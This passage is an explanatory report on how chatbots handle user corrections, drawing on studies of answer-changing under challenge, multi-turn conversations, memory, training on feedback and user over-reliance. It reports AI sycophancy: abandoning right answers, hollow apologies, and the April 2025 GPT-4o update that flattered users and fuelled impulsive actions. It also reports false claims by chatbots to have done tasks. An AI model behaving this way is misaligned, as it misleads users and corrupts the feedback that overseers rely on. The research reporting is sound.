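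Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, used that exact challenge on multiple-choice questions, which makes it possible to work out how much a change of answer is worth. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, got 66 per cent of general knowledge and academic questions right at first. After the challenge, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones. For 1,000 questions, that gives:

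| | Right after the challenge | Wrong after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (660) | 570 | 90 |
| Wrong at first (340) | 147 | 193 |

When challenged, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 147 cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 90. In some of the 193 cases where it was wrong both times, it also switched from one wrong answer to another. A changed answer is therefore right at most 62 per cent of the time, which is no better than the 66 per cent accuracy of the model's first answers. An answer it keeps is right at least 75 per cent of the time. With this model, an unchanged answer is mildly reassuring, and a changed one mainly shows that the question was hard for the model.

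The challenge still raised the model's overall accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, because it corrected more answers than it spoiled. Lee gives a rule for when this happens. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The result is positive when a is below c/(c + k), which is 76 per cent for Qwen3-4B on these questions. The better a model is at a task, the more right answers a challenge puts at risk, so asking "Are you sure?" makes least sense when the chatbot is usually right.

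The benefit also depended on how much the model could write before answering. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. Lee argues that tests of sycophancy should therefore allow full replies and count how often models correct wrong answers as well as how often they abandon right ones. Adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it firmer stopped it from abandoning right answers, but also stopped nearly all of its corrections.

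*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for short factual answers, where challenges that gave no reason led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. This may be because a model can rework a reasoning problem and find its mistake, but can't do the same with a half-remembered date, as in Dana's question about Porto. The same research found that models are swayed mostly by the answer a user names, not by being told they are wrong. "Wrong, it's 2018" would then work largely because it contains "2018", and would work about as well if Dana had misremembered the year.

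The wording of the challenge also matters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested eleven versions, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and found that models gave way more often to the aggressive ones, so a single figure for how often models give way is hard to interpret. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers across ten models, and notes that each current sycophancy test uses its own set wording. Lee's models are also far smaller than those behind popular chatbots, so the exact percentages will not carry over, but a changed answer will be hard to interpret for any model that sometimes abandons right answers and sometimes corrects wrong ones.

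### Tasks spread over several messages

A correction also makes the conversation longer, and models do worse when the instructions for a task are scattered across several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for 600 tasks in areas such as programming, maths and summarising. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. A simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready, then gave at most one new fact per message.

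Fifteen models performed 39 per cent worse on average when they received a task in pieces than when they received it all at once. They did nearly as well as usual when all the pieces came together as a list, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The models became only a little less capable. In repeated runs of the same task, their best results fell by 16 per cent, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

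Laban and colleagues trace the loss largely to early guessing. A model that knows only that someone makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 might answer three hours instead of asking for more details. When it learns that some melt, it should start again and get five hours, but models tended to build on their earlier answer. They also paid too little attention to the middle of the conversation, and in long replies they made assumptions that they later confused with the user's requirements.

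Newer models still have this problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused 414 of these tasks with eight models and added a change of mind. For instance, a simulated customer buying four bags suggests making it two, then either confirms the change or drops the idea. The figures for individual models are averages over the four types of task.

| Tasks completed correctly | All in one message | Over several messages | Change confirmed | Change dropped |
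|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 62% | 62% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% | 63% | 46% | 60% |
| All eight models | 92% | 55% | 50% | 47% |

On average, suggestions the user had withdrawn did more harm than suggestions the user had confirmed. The new errors often contained the rejected or outdated detail, as though mentioning it were enough to put it into effect. The same confusion could explain the recurring error in the court case. Programming was a partial exception, where GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 85 per cent in every version of the conversation.

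The size of the loss depends on the task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a drop of 17 per cent on factual questions that need several steps, and 11.7 per cent when the models could look up documents. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports drops of up to roughly 30 per cent when the request changed during the conversation.

All of these conversations used simulated users. Laban and colleagues think real users would get worse results, because the simulated ones always stayed on topic and eventually supplied everything the model needed. On the other hand, few people would spread a maths problem over five messages. But splitting a task into just two messages, which is well within normal use, was enough to make GPT-4o less reliable.

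Evidence from real questions points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own questions, GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on opening questions and 59 on the first follow-ups, but the follow-ups may simply have been harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7 to 68.6 per cent between the first request and the second follow-up, but warns that its scoring method may account for some of the decline.

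### When to start again

Laban and colleagues compared several ways to recover from a conversation that has gone wrong. On four types of task, GPT-4o succeeded 59 per cent of the time when the user gave the instructions piece by piece. The success rate rose to 77 per cent when the user then restated everything in a final message, and to 91 per cent when the model instead received the same pieces in a single message with no prior conversation. Restating the request in the same chat thus recovered roughly half of the loss from giving instructions piecemeal, and starting afresh recovered nearly all of it. The model's earlier wrong answers apparently continue to impair its performance even when the full instructions follow them.

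Starting again therefore makes most sense when the user has given the requirements bit by bit or changed some of them, or when the chatbot keeps repeating an error after being corrected. Some users seem to have discovered this. In the WildChat logs, Shaikh and colleagues classed 10.7 per cent of sessions as fresh attempts at something the user had tried within the previous half hour. They also found that users corrected or reworded something in 12 per cent of cases at the start of a conversation, but in 30 per cent if they had just done so in the previous message. Difficult tasks would produce the same pattern, so the earlier problems may not have caused the later ones.

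The new message should state the final requirements without their history. In the experiment with the bags, models scored about six points lower when a single message gave the old number and then changed it than when it gave only the new one. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot to summarise everything it has been told and pasting the summary into a new chat. Because models often treat abandoned ideas as current, the user should read the summary before pasting it.

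Correcting is still better when the mistake is small and self-contained. Dana has no reason to throw away a good page because one year is wrong. Models also perform well in long conversations if each step stands on its own. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document two sentences at a time, quality did not drop.

### Apologies, questions and admissions of doubt

Designers used to plan in advance how a system would repair a conversation. In 2007, Horvitz and Paek described a telephone system that predicted when a call was about to go wrong and transferred the caller to a human receptionist before they lost patience. An LLM generates its apologies and questions the same way it generates the rest of its text, and they can affect users largely regardless of whether the problem is solved.

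A chatbot's apology is a poor sign that it has changed its answer. When challenged, OLMo-2 7B, one of the models in Lee's experiment, began 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize". Yet it usually kept its answer, abandoning only about 20 per cent of its right answers and correcting about a third of its wrong ones. Shaikh and colleagues make a similar complaint about phrases such as "I understand", which chatbots use more than people do and which can give a false impression of understanding.

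Other responses give the user information or options. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which conversations felt like less effort when systems explained what they had failed to understand and listed options for what to do next. Users also had more trust that the system was dealing with what they said. When an LLM expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people relied less on its answers, which helps when the answer is wrong but does harm when it is right. In one study, links to sources worked better because they helped people reject wrong answers.

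Clarifying questions can prevent errors that users would otherwise have to catch. Zheng and colleagues tested what else these questions do by having 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either answered at once or first asked two questions about their preferences. One task was to choose a smart lock and have it installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether participants wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. Two of the three answers each participant received contained a planted mistake, such as an installation date that was too late. The mistake always broke a requirement in the written instructions, so participants could find it by checking the answer against them.

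Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect. The assistant's answers did match their preferences better, which could justify some of the extra acceptance, but not accepting an answer that broke a stated requirement.

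Participants were most likely to miss mistakes in the part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. A participant who had asked for a professional installer, and saw one in the answer, was less likely to notice that the installer would come too late. Participants seem to have taken the assistant's questions, and an answer that fitted their replies, as evidence of accuracy as well as understanding. Before the results were in, 143 of the 180 participants had reported that they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they work with AI.

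## Do users' corrections improve the system?

Tom said "Sorry, 2018," and will probably get the year right the next time somebody asks about the Lyon office. The chatbot also put 2018 in its new draft, but it may write 2016 again next week. Dana's correction can last in three ways.

| Where the correction is | Who can benefit | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Dana, in this chat | While the model still receives that part of the chat |
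| Stored memory about the user | Dana, in later chats | Until Dana or the system changes it |
| Training data | Anyone who uses a later model | As long as that model is in use |

### The conversation and stored memory

An LLM's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change while people chat with it. Dana's correction works only because it is part of the conversation that the model receives with each new message. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that a model can use text from a conversation only while it remains in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. A new chat starts without the correction unless the service has stored it elsewhere.

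ChatGPT and Claude can both store details from chats outside the model and add relevant ones to later conversations. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it mostly saved what users clearly asked it to remember. A year later OpenAI added a background process that builds memories from past chats, and in June 2026 it began releasing a more capable version. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the system has a note that a user is going to Singapore in July and rewrites it after the trip to say that the user went.

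According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can correct a remembered detail by telling ChatGPT the detail is wrong or, where the controls are available, by editing the memory itself. Claude sorts its notes by topic and saves them during the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved, and Claude uses the new date in the next conversation. If a user edits a topic, the change applies to every later conversation.

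Both services mainly store details about the user's work, preferences and circumstances, so the Lyon date might be saved as part of Dana's project, but a correction about Roman history probably would not be. Stored memory also helps only the user it belongs to. If Tom asks the same chatbot about Lyon from his own account, he may still get 2016.

Errors can persist in memory too. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete what ChatGPT or Claude saved from it, and ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option leaves the original source in place. If the service had already saved 2016 as the opening year, Dana might have to correct the memory as well as the draft.

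A chatbot's promise to remember something is weak evidence that it has saved anything. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined WildChat conversations in which users asked for things the model could not do, and found that some replies included false claims to have done them. Users can check more reliably on the memory page in the settings.

### Training a later model

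A correction can reach other users if the developer trains on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on the chats of individual users who allow it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review, for instance to train models that help enforce its rules. OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default, so a correction that an employee makes on a company account will probably not reach users outside the company.

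Rating a single answer, even just to flag a wrong date, can allow the AI's developer to train on the whole conversation. If a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after removing the link to the user's account.

These policies permit training but don't guarantee that any particular correction will change a model. User feedback has contributed to at least one improvement. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue and combined them with other labelled data to train reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. OpenAI used these models to train GPT-4, which made things up less often than GPT-3.5. Because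 OpenAI mixed the two kinds of data, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from user feedback.

### What users think happens

Many users have only a vague idea of what happens to their messages. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed it lasted for only one conversation, and started a new chat when the model was stuck on a flawed instruction. Others thought their chats went into the training data, and one worried that this happened "from the very beginning". A third group described something closer to the notes ChatGPT actually keeps. Many admitted they did not know, and even an AI researcher among them had never used the feature.

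The model does not learn from a correction as the user types. The correction disappears with the chat if memory is off, though a developer may train on it later. Someone who believes the model learns immediately might expect a single correction to fix the answer for everybody.

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about feedback in May 2023. Most had used the rating buttons, and 152 had also written comments. The most common main reason for writing was to contribute to the development of AI. Of the 152, 47.4 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that their reasons for writing had been addressed, and only 11.2 per cent had received any follow-up from OpenAI. The researchers sought out people who had given feedback, so other users may know even less about what happens to it.

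Users also have little reason to help. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) tested feedback features with eBay users and staff and found that the features often promised users no clear benefit. A message such as "your feedback will help improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people tend to give each other detailed feedback only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the effort and the social downsides. Dana has a reason to write whatever will fix the current draft, but not to add an explanation to help a future model.

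The design of the chat window can affect users' feedback to some extent. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete tasks with ordinary ChatGPT and with a version that offered help in giving feedback. Participants gave more frequent and higher-quality feedback with the second version.

### Training on complaints

The simplest way to train a model on users' ordinary messages is to raise the probability of answers that users praised and lower the probability of answers they complained about. Liu and colleagues tried this on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Mistral generally improved, but Vicuna's score hardly changed on short questions and fell on long ones.

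This method ignores what the user wrote, so "No, 2018" counts the same as "thats wrong". Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the content of complaints would help. They took conversations that seemed to contain a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers, either from the user's request alone or from the request, the original answer and the complaint. They then trained the small models to imitate about 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. Since GPT-4o-mini wrote both kinds, any difference between the trained models should come from the extra information.

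They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers, using a different scale for each test. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model, and source of the conversations | MT-Bench: request only | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: request only | WildBench: with complaint |
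|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Three of the four MT-Bench scores were higher when the training answers used the complaints than when they didn't, but all four WildBench scores were lower. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any training.

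Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer questions already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned from complaints to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. Their error-prone automatic labelling could also be to blame, since many of the messages it labelled as complaints were probably ordinary ones. If so, the result reflects the difficulty of finding real corrections more than their value.

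### Is the evaluation at fault?

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that corrections are useful but that the usual way of scoring answers hides their value. It focuses on another test by Liu and colleagues, in which a reward model compared GPT-4o-mini's answers that used the user's complaint with those that did not. For the LMSYS conversations, the reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint only 48 per cent of the time when it was shown the complaint, and 19 per cent when it was shown only the original request.

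Some of those losses may be fair. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions wanting a vegan one, a vegan recipe is not a better answer to the original request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore used a model to select complaints that would apply to anybody asking the same question. This left 47.9 per cent of the complaints they had found in real conversations. Dana's correction would qualify, because the Lyon office opened in 2018 regardless of who is asking.

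They also needed cases in which they knew what was wrong. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and maths, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer in four different ways:

- swapping cause and effect
- leaving out a crucial detail
- replacing a name, number or other key item with a wrong one
- reversing a logical condition

In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users loses that condition and deletes every user. For each error, Gemini also wrote a short complaint explaining how to fix it. A manual check of 64 of the altered answers found that 92 per cent were wrong.

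Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the 2,000 altered answers and 1,000 answers from real conversations, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro first judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without being shown the complaint. The last two rows of the table cover only cases in which the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not.

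| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed without the complaint | 86% | 49% |
| Planted errors fixed with the complaint | 96% | 81% |
| Real problems fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Real problems fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge chose the only fixed answer, planted errors | 55% | 81% |
| Judge chose the only fixed answer, real problems | 34% | 54% |

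(For Qwen on planted errors, the paper's text gives 43 and 78 per cent, but its detailed results average to the figures shown here.)

More informative complaints helped more. Qwen fixed about 32 percentage points more of the planted errors when the complaint explained the solution, 17 points more when it only described the problem, and 10 points more when it amounted to "wrong". So even the hymn user's "thats wrong" might have some value as feedback, though much less than the hymn's title.

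More surprisingly, the judge chose the wrong revision in 63 per cent of the real conversations where only one of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions had fixed the problem. Yet at least 96 per cent of the time, it chose the original o3 answer over an altered version that differed only by the planted error, so it could evidently spot an error when little else had changed. Revisions made without the complaint contained more changes of style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that these changes distracted the judge.

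They also propose that models are bad at judging fixes they could not have made themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly 88 per cent of the time when it could fix that error without help, but 72 per cent when it had needed the complaint. If this holds generally, automatic scoring will most undervalue the corrections that the model could learn the most from.

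### How far the reply goes

The results on real conversations depend on whether the judge correctly decided which problems were fixed. When people checked a sample of these decisions, agreement was strong for the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but weak for the real conversations (0.24). The rises from 70 to 89 per cent and from 26 to 53 per cent are therefore much less certain than they look. The same decisions determined which cases went into the last row of the table, so when the judge seemed to prefer an answer that was still wrong, the mistake may sometimes have been in the earlier decision about which answer was wrong.

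Real users can also be wrong. The complaints about planted errors were written to be correct, but the test on real conversations counted a revision as successful if it did what the user asked. It could therefore have counted changing a correct year to a wrong one at a user's request as a success. Since models often accept wrong answers that users suggest, this test may overstate how much real corrections improve accuracy.

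Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models. They showed that a complaint helps a model revise the answer being complained about, whereas Liu and colleagues asked whether thousands of complaints would make a later model better at new questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training but have not tested this.

Bias in the judge does not easily explain the training results either. GPT-4 scored both MT-Bench and WildBench, and the models trained with complaints mostly did better on MT-Bench. A judge that always undervalued feedback should have given them lower scores on both. The bias could still be stronger on WildBench, since its questions are harder and a judge may miss more of the improvements. Repeating the training with accurately labelled complaints, and scoring the models on questions with checkable answers, would help explain the results.

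### Rating buttons and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, though not necessarily because it was right. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a chapter. The chatbot could praise the writing or point out that two of the dates conflict. If users give praise a thumbs-up more often, a model trained on their ratings will learn to praise more, even when a chapter's dates conflict.

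Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. An update to GPT-4o, which finished rolling out on 25 April, added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

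OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause the problem, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which probably made the shift larger. It did not publish a test of the update without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

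The checks before the launch failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who had the update seemed to like it. If people rate agreeable answers too highly, that bias will affect tests based on ratings as well as training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before launches and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason not to launch it.

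### Whether users prefer agreeable answers

In experiments published in *Science* and cited by Yan and colleagues, people preferred sycophantic AI, which supports OpenAI's explanation. But many of the people Volpato and colleagues interviewed worried about being told what they wanted to hear. The same person may dislike flattery in general and still enjoy a particular answer without recognising it as flattery.

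How long people use a model may also matter. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that becomes tiresome, but it will help less when users never discover that the advice was bad. For example, someone might stay on poor terms with a friend and remain grateful to the chatbot for taking their side.

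Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring what users learn instead of what they like, which is all a thumbs-up shows. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) quizzed novices before and after they used a chatbot to find faults in a machine learning project, asking which explanations of the faults they believed and how confident they were. The study concluded that sycophantic models mislead novices.

Written reactions contain more information than ratings, but they need interpretation. The user with the Canadian court case typed "thanks" after supplying most of the facts, and a system that treated this as praise would reward ChatGPT for the user's work. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) tries to prevent such mistakes by using a model to first classify whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. The model excludes sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort and settling for an imperfect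 answer. A developer can also check a correction such as "No, 2018" against another source before training on it.

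## When do people check an answer and when do they accept it?

Users' corrections can improve later models, but most replies to a chatbot's answers contain none. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified the messages that users sent straight after an answer as checking, challenging or accepting. Suppose a chatbot tells Dana that, according to company records, the Lyon office opened in 2016. If Dana replies "Which records?" or "Are you sure?", the message counts as checking. If Dana says the year is wrong or gives another one, it counts as challenging. If Dana goes on to ask about the Porto office, it counts as accepting.

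The conversations came from WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats. A language model labelled 489,283 messages and set aside a quarter of them, mostly because the answer contained nothing to check or the user did not respond to it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of the remaining 368,644 cases. The rate was 30.3 per cent in ShareChat and 25.2 per cent in WildChat.

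These figures are rough. One person reviewed a sample without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 92 per cent of the challenges and 89 per cent of the checks, but only 81 per cent of the acceptances. If the last figure holds for the whole collection, the model wrongly counted about one message in seven as accepting. Some of those may have been checks or challenges, and others may not have belonged in the count.

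### Appeals to authority

Checking is easier when an answer shows where its claims come from. The chatbot appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9 per cent of answers but gave a web address in only 1.33 per cent, a ratio of about 24 to 1. However, an automatic search identified these appeals, and only two thirds of a sample of about 20 flagged answers contained one, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1.

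The saved conversations may also leave out sources that users saw on screen. In these records, only 0.5 per cent of answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, contain a web address. Yet the Perplexity answers that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) collected for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* came with five to ten sources each. The figure of 1.33 per cent is therefore a better description of the records than of what chatbots offered their users.

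### What a hedge changes

Biswas and Lin also tested whether users respond differently when an answer expresses uncertainty, for example with "may be". They report the result as a relative risk ratio, which compares how often users check with how often they accept:

relative risk ratio = [P(check) ÷ P(accept), for hedged answers] ÷ [P(check) ÷ P(accept), for other answers]

After the researchers adjusted for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation, the number of users who checked an answer for each one who accepted it was 1.10 times as high for hedged answers as for unhedged ones. For challenging, the figure was 1.04. For example, if 150 users checked an unhedged answer and 200 challenged it for every 1,000 who accepted it, then 165 would check a hedged answer and 208 would challenge it for every 1,000 who accepted it.

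Both increases are small, and hedging may not have caused them. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, and users have more reason to query those answers however they are worded. The ratios were larger when the chatbot refused part or all of a request (1.83 for checking and 2.09 for challenging) and when the answer contained a web address (1.73 and 1.86). Users probably queried answers with links more often because some had already asked for sources, and people who ask for sources also tend to ask further questions.

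In conversations about technical problems, users checked hedged answers slightly more (1.08) but challenged them less (0.86). A user told that a fault "may be" in the cable has a reason to ask how to find out, and less reason to object. But the wording of an answer helps little in predicting what the user will do next. A statistical model given only the features of the answer scored 0.55 at predicting the reply, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One given the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59.

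### Where the questioning happens

Users question the AI heavily in some conversations and hardly at all in others. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five usable replies, the most heavily questioned tenth had a check or a challenge in at least 70.6 per cent of those replies. That tenth included 14.0 per cent of the conversations that began with a technical problem, 12.4 per cent of those that began with a request for information and 5.2 per cent of those that began with writing. When a repair hasn't worked, users have something definite to report, but when a paragraph is dull they may only ask for another version.

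Shaikh and colleagues' logs leave it unclear whether one correction makes another more likely or some tasks go badly throughout. Biswas and Lin found that the next message after a challenge was another challenge 34.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.1 per cent after an acceptance. To separate the two explanations, they shuffled the messages within each conversation, which keeps the number of challenges the same but removes any effect of one message on the next. The gap shrank only from 24.6 to 18.3 percentage points. About three quarters of the repetition therefore comes from differences between conversations, such as a harder task or a more critical user, and at most a quarter comes from the order of messages.

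### When the work looks finished

Users may question an answer less when it comes as a finished product. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A version of Claude judged whether each one showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. In 12.3 per cent of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

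| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several messages | +9.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

When people asked for an artifact, such as a program or a web page, they gave more instructions but questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests three reasons. A polished result may look as though it needs no checking. Facts may matter less in these tasks, since someone designing a web page cares mainly about how it looks and works. Or people may test the result elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and only the first would be concerning.

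These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that technical conversations attract the most questioning. Somebody who asks why an old program keeps crashing already knows that something is wrong, unlike somebody who asks for a new one. Biswas and Lin also left Claude out of their data because its conversations came in an incompatible format.

Anthropic studied its own product, used its own model to classify the conversations and helped develop the list of skills. Its first piece of advice to users is to stay in the conversation, which also serves its commercial interests. It supports that advice with the finding that users who refined their work over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Part of that difference is probably due to length, since every behaviour has more chances to appear in a longer conversation. The finding about artifacts is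 less flattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe, but the people in the sample were probably early adopters already comfortable with AI.

### What silence in a log can mean

When a user says nothing about an answer, a log doesn't show whether they believed it. Dana might have believed the answer, looked up the Lyon date in the company records before asking about Porto, or decided that 2016 was wrong and corrected it in the document without telling the chatbot. Biswas and Lin use "accepting" only to mean that the user went on without a visible check or challenge.

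The last answer in a conversation is even harder to interpret. Biswas and Lin had to leave it out because no message followed it. Some users left because they had what they needed, others because they had given up. The user in Erdal's collection who caught ChatGPT inventing a quotation left without replying to the final version, so the log contains no objection to it.

Experiments can record some checking that chat transcripts don't show, such as clicks on links to sources. When Kim and colleagues gave people answers with such links, participants opened at least one in about 26 per cent of cases.

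A question in a log does not prove that the user resisted the answer either. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people using a version of GPT-4 whose answers contained planted errors. Participants ranked items by usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model to defend its mistakes. For example, its answers might include the claim that matches are crucial on the Moon because there is so little oxygen, although matches need oxygen to burn.

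In the ranking task, some of the people who relied most on the wrong answers had paused for a long time, typed and deleted text, and questioned the model before adopting its ranking. Their questions would count as checking in a log, but they were questioning the same model that had made the error, and it gave them a confident explanation. This pattern comes from only nine participants, and the researchers inferred the hesitation from pauses and keystrokes, supported by what participants later wrote about their strategies.

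### How to calculate over-reliance

Researchers can measure over-reliance only if they know which answers were wrong. In August 2024, Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from Theta, an invented LLM that Chen and colleagues later used in their video experiment. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies gave only the answer, and others added an explanation, three links to sources or both.

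| Theta's reply | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Over-reliance, shown in the last column, is the share of wrong answers that people follow. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that they reject, or 100 per cent minus the middle column. For replies with both an explanation and sources, over-reliance was 76.9 per cent and under-reliance was 20.1 per cent.

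Chatbots are usually right more than half the time, so consider one that is right about 900 questions out of 1,000. If people treated its replies as they treated Theta's with an explanation and sources, the result would be:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (900) | 719 | 181 |
| Advice is wrong (100) | 77 | 23 |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls following right advice correct adherence, rejecting right advice detrimental override, following wrong advice detrimental adherence, and rejecting wrong advice corrective override. People followed 77 of the 100 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 77 per cent. Dividing by all 1,000 answers instead would give less than 8 per cent and greatly understate how often people accepted wrong advice. People rejected 181 of the 900 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 20 per cent.

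People would end up with 742 correct answers, 719 by rightly following the chatbot and 23 by rightly rejecting its answer. Someone who always followed the chatbot would get 900, despite an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent. With a chatbot this accurate and questions this hard, people lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. Blind trust still isn't sensible in general, because one wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than many needless doubts.

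The best form of reply also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In the experiment, where Theta was right half the time, participants got 52.6 per cent of questions right when it gave only sources and 51.5 per cent when it also gave an explanation. If they had reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would have got 69 per cent right with sources alone and 74 per cent with both. The combination would do better than sources alone once the chatbot was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. But people might behave differently once they noticed that a chatbot was usually right.

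As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants who agreed with Theta were not always following it. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly without help, so many participants would have given Theta's wrong answers anyway.

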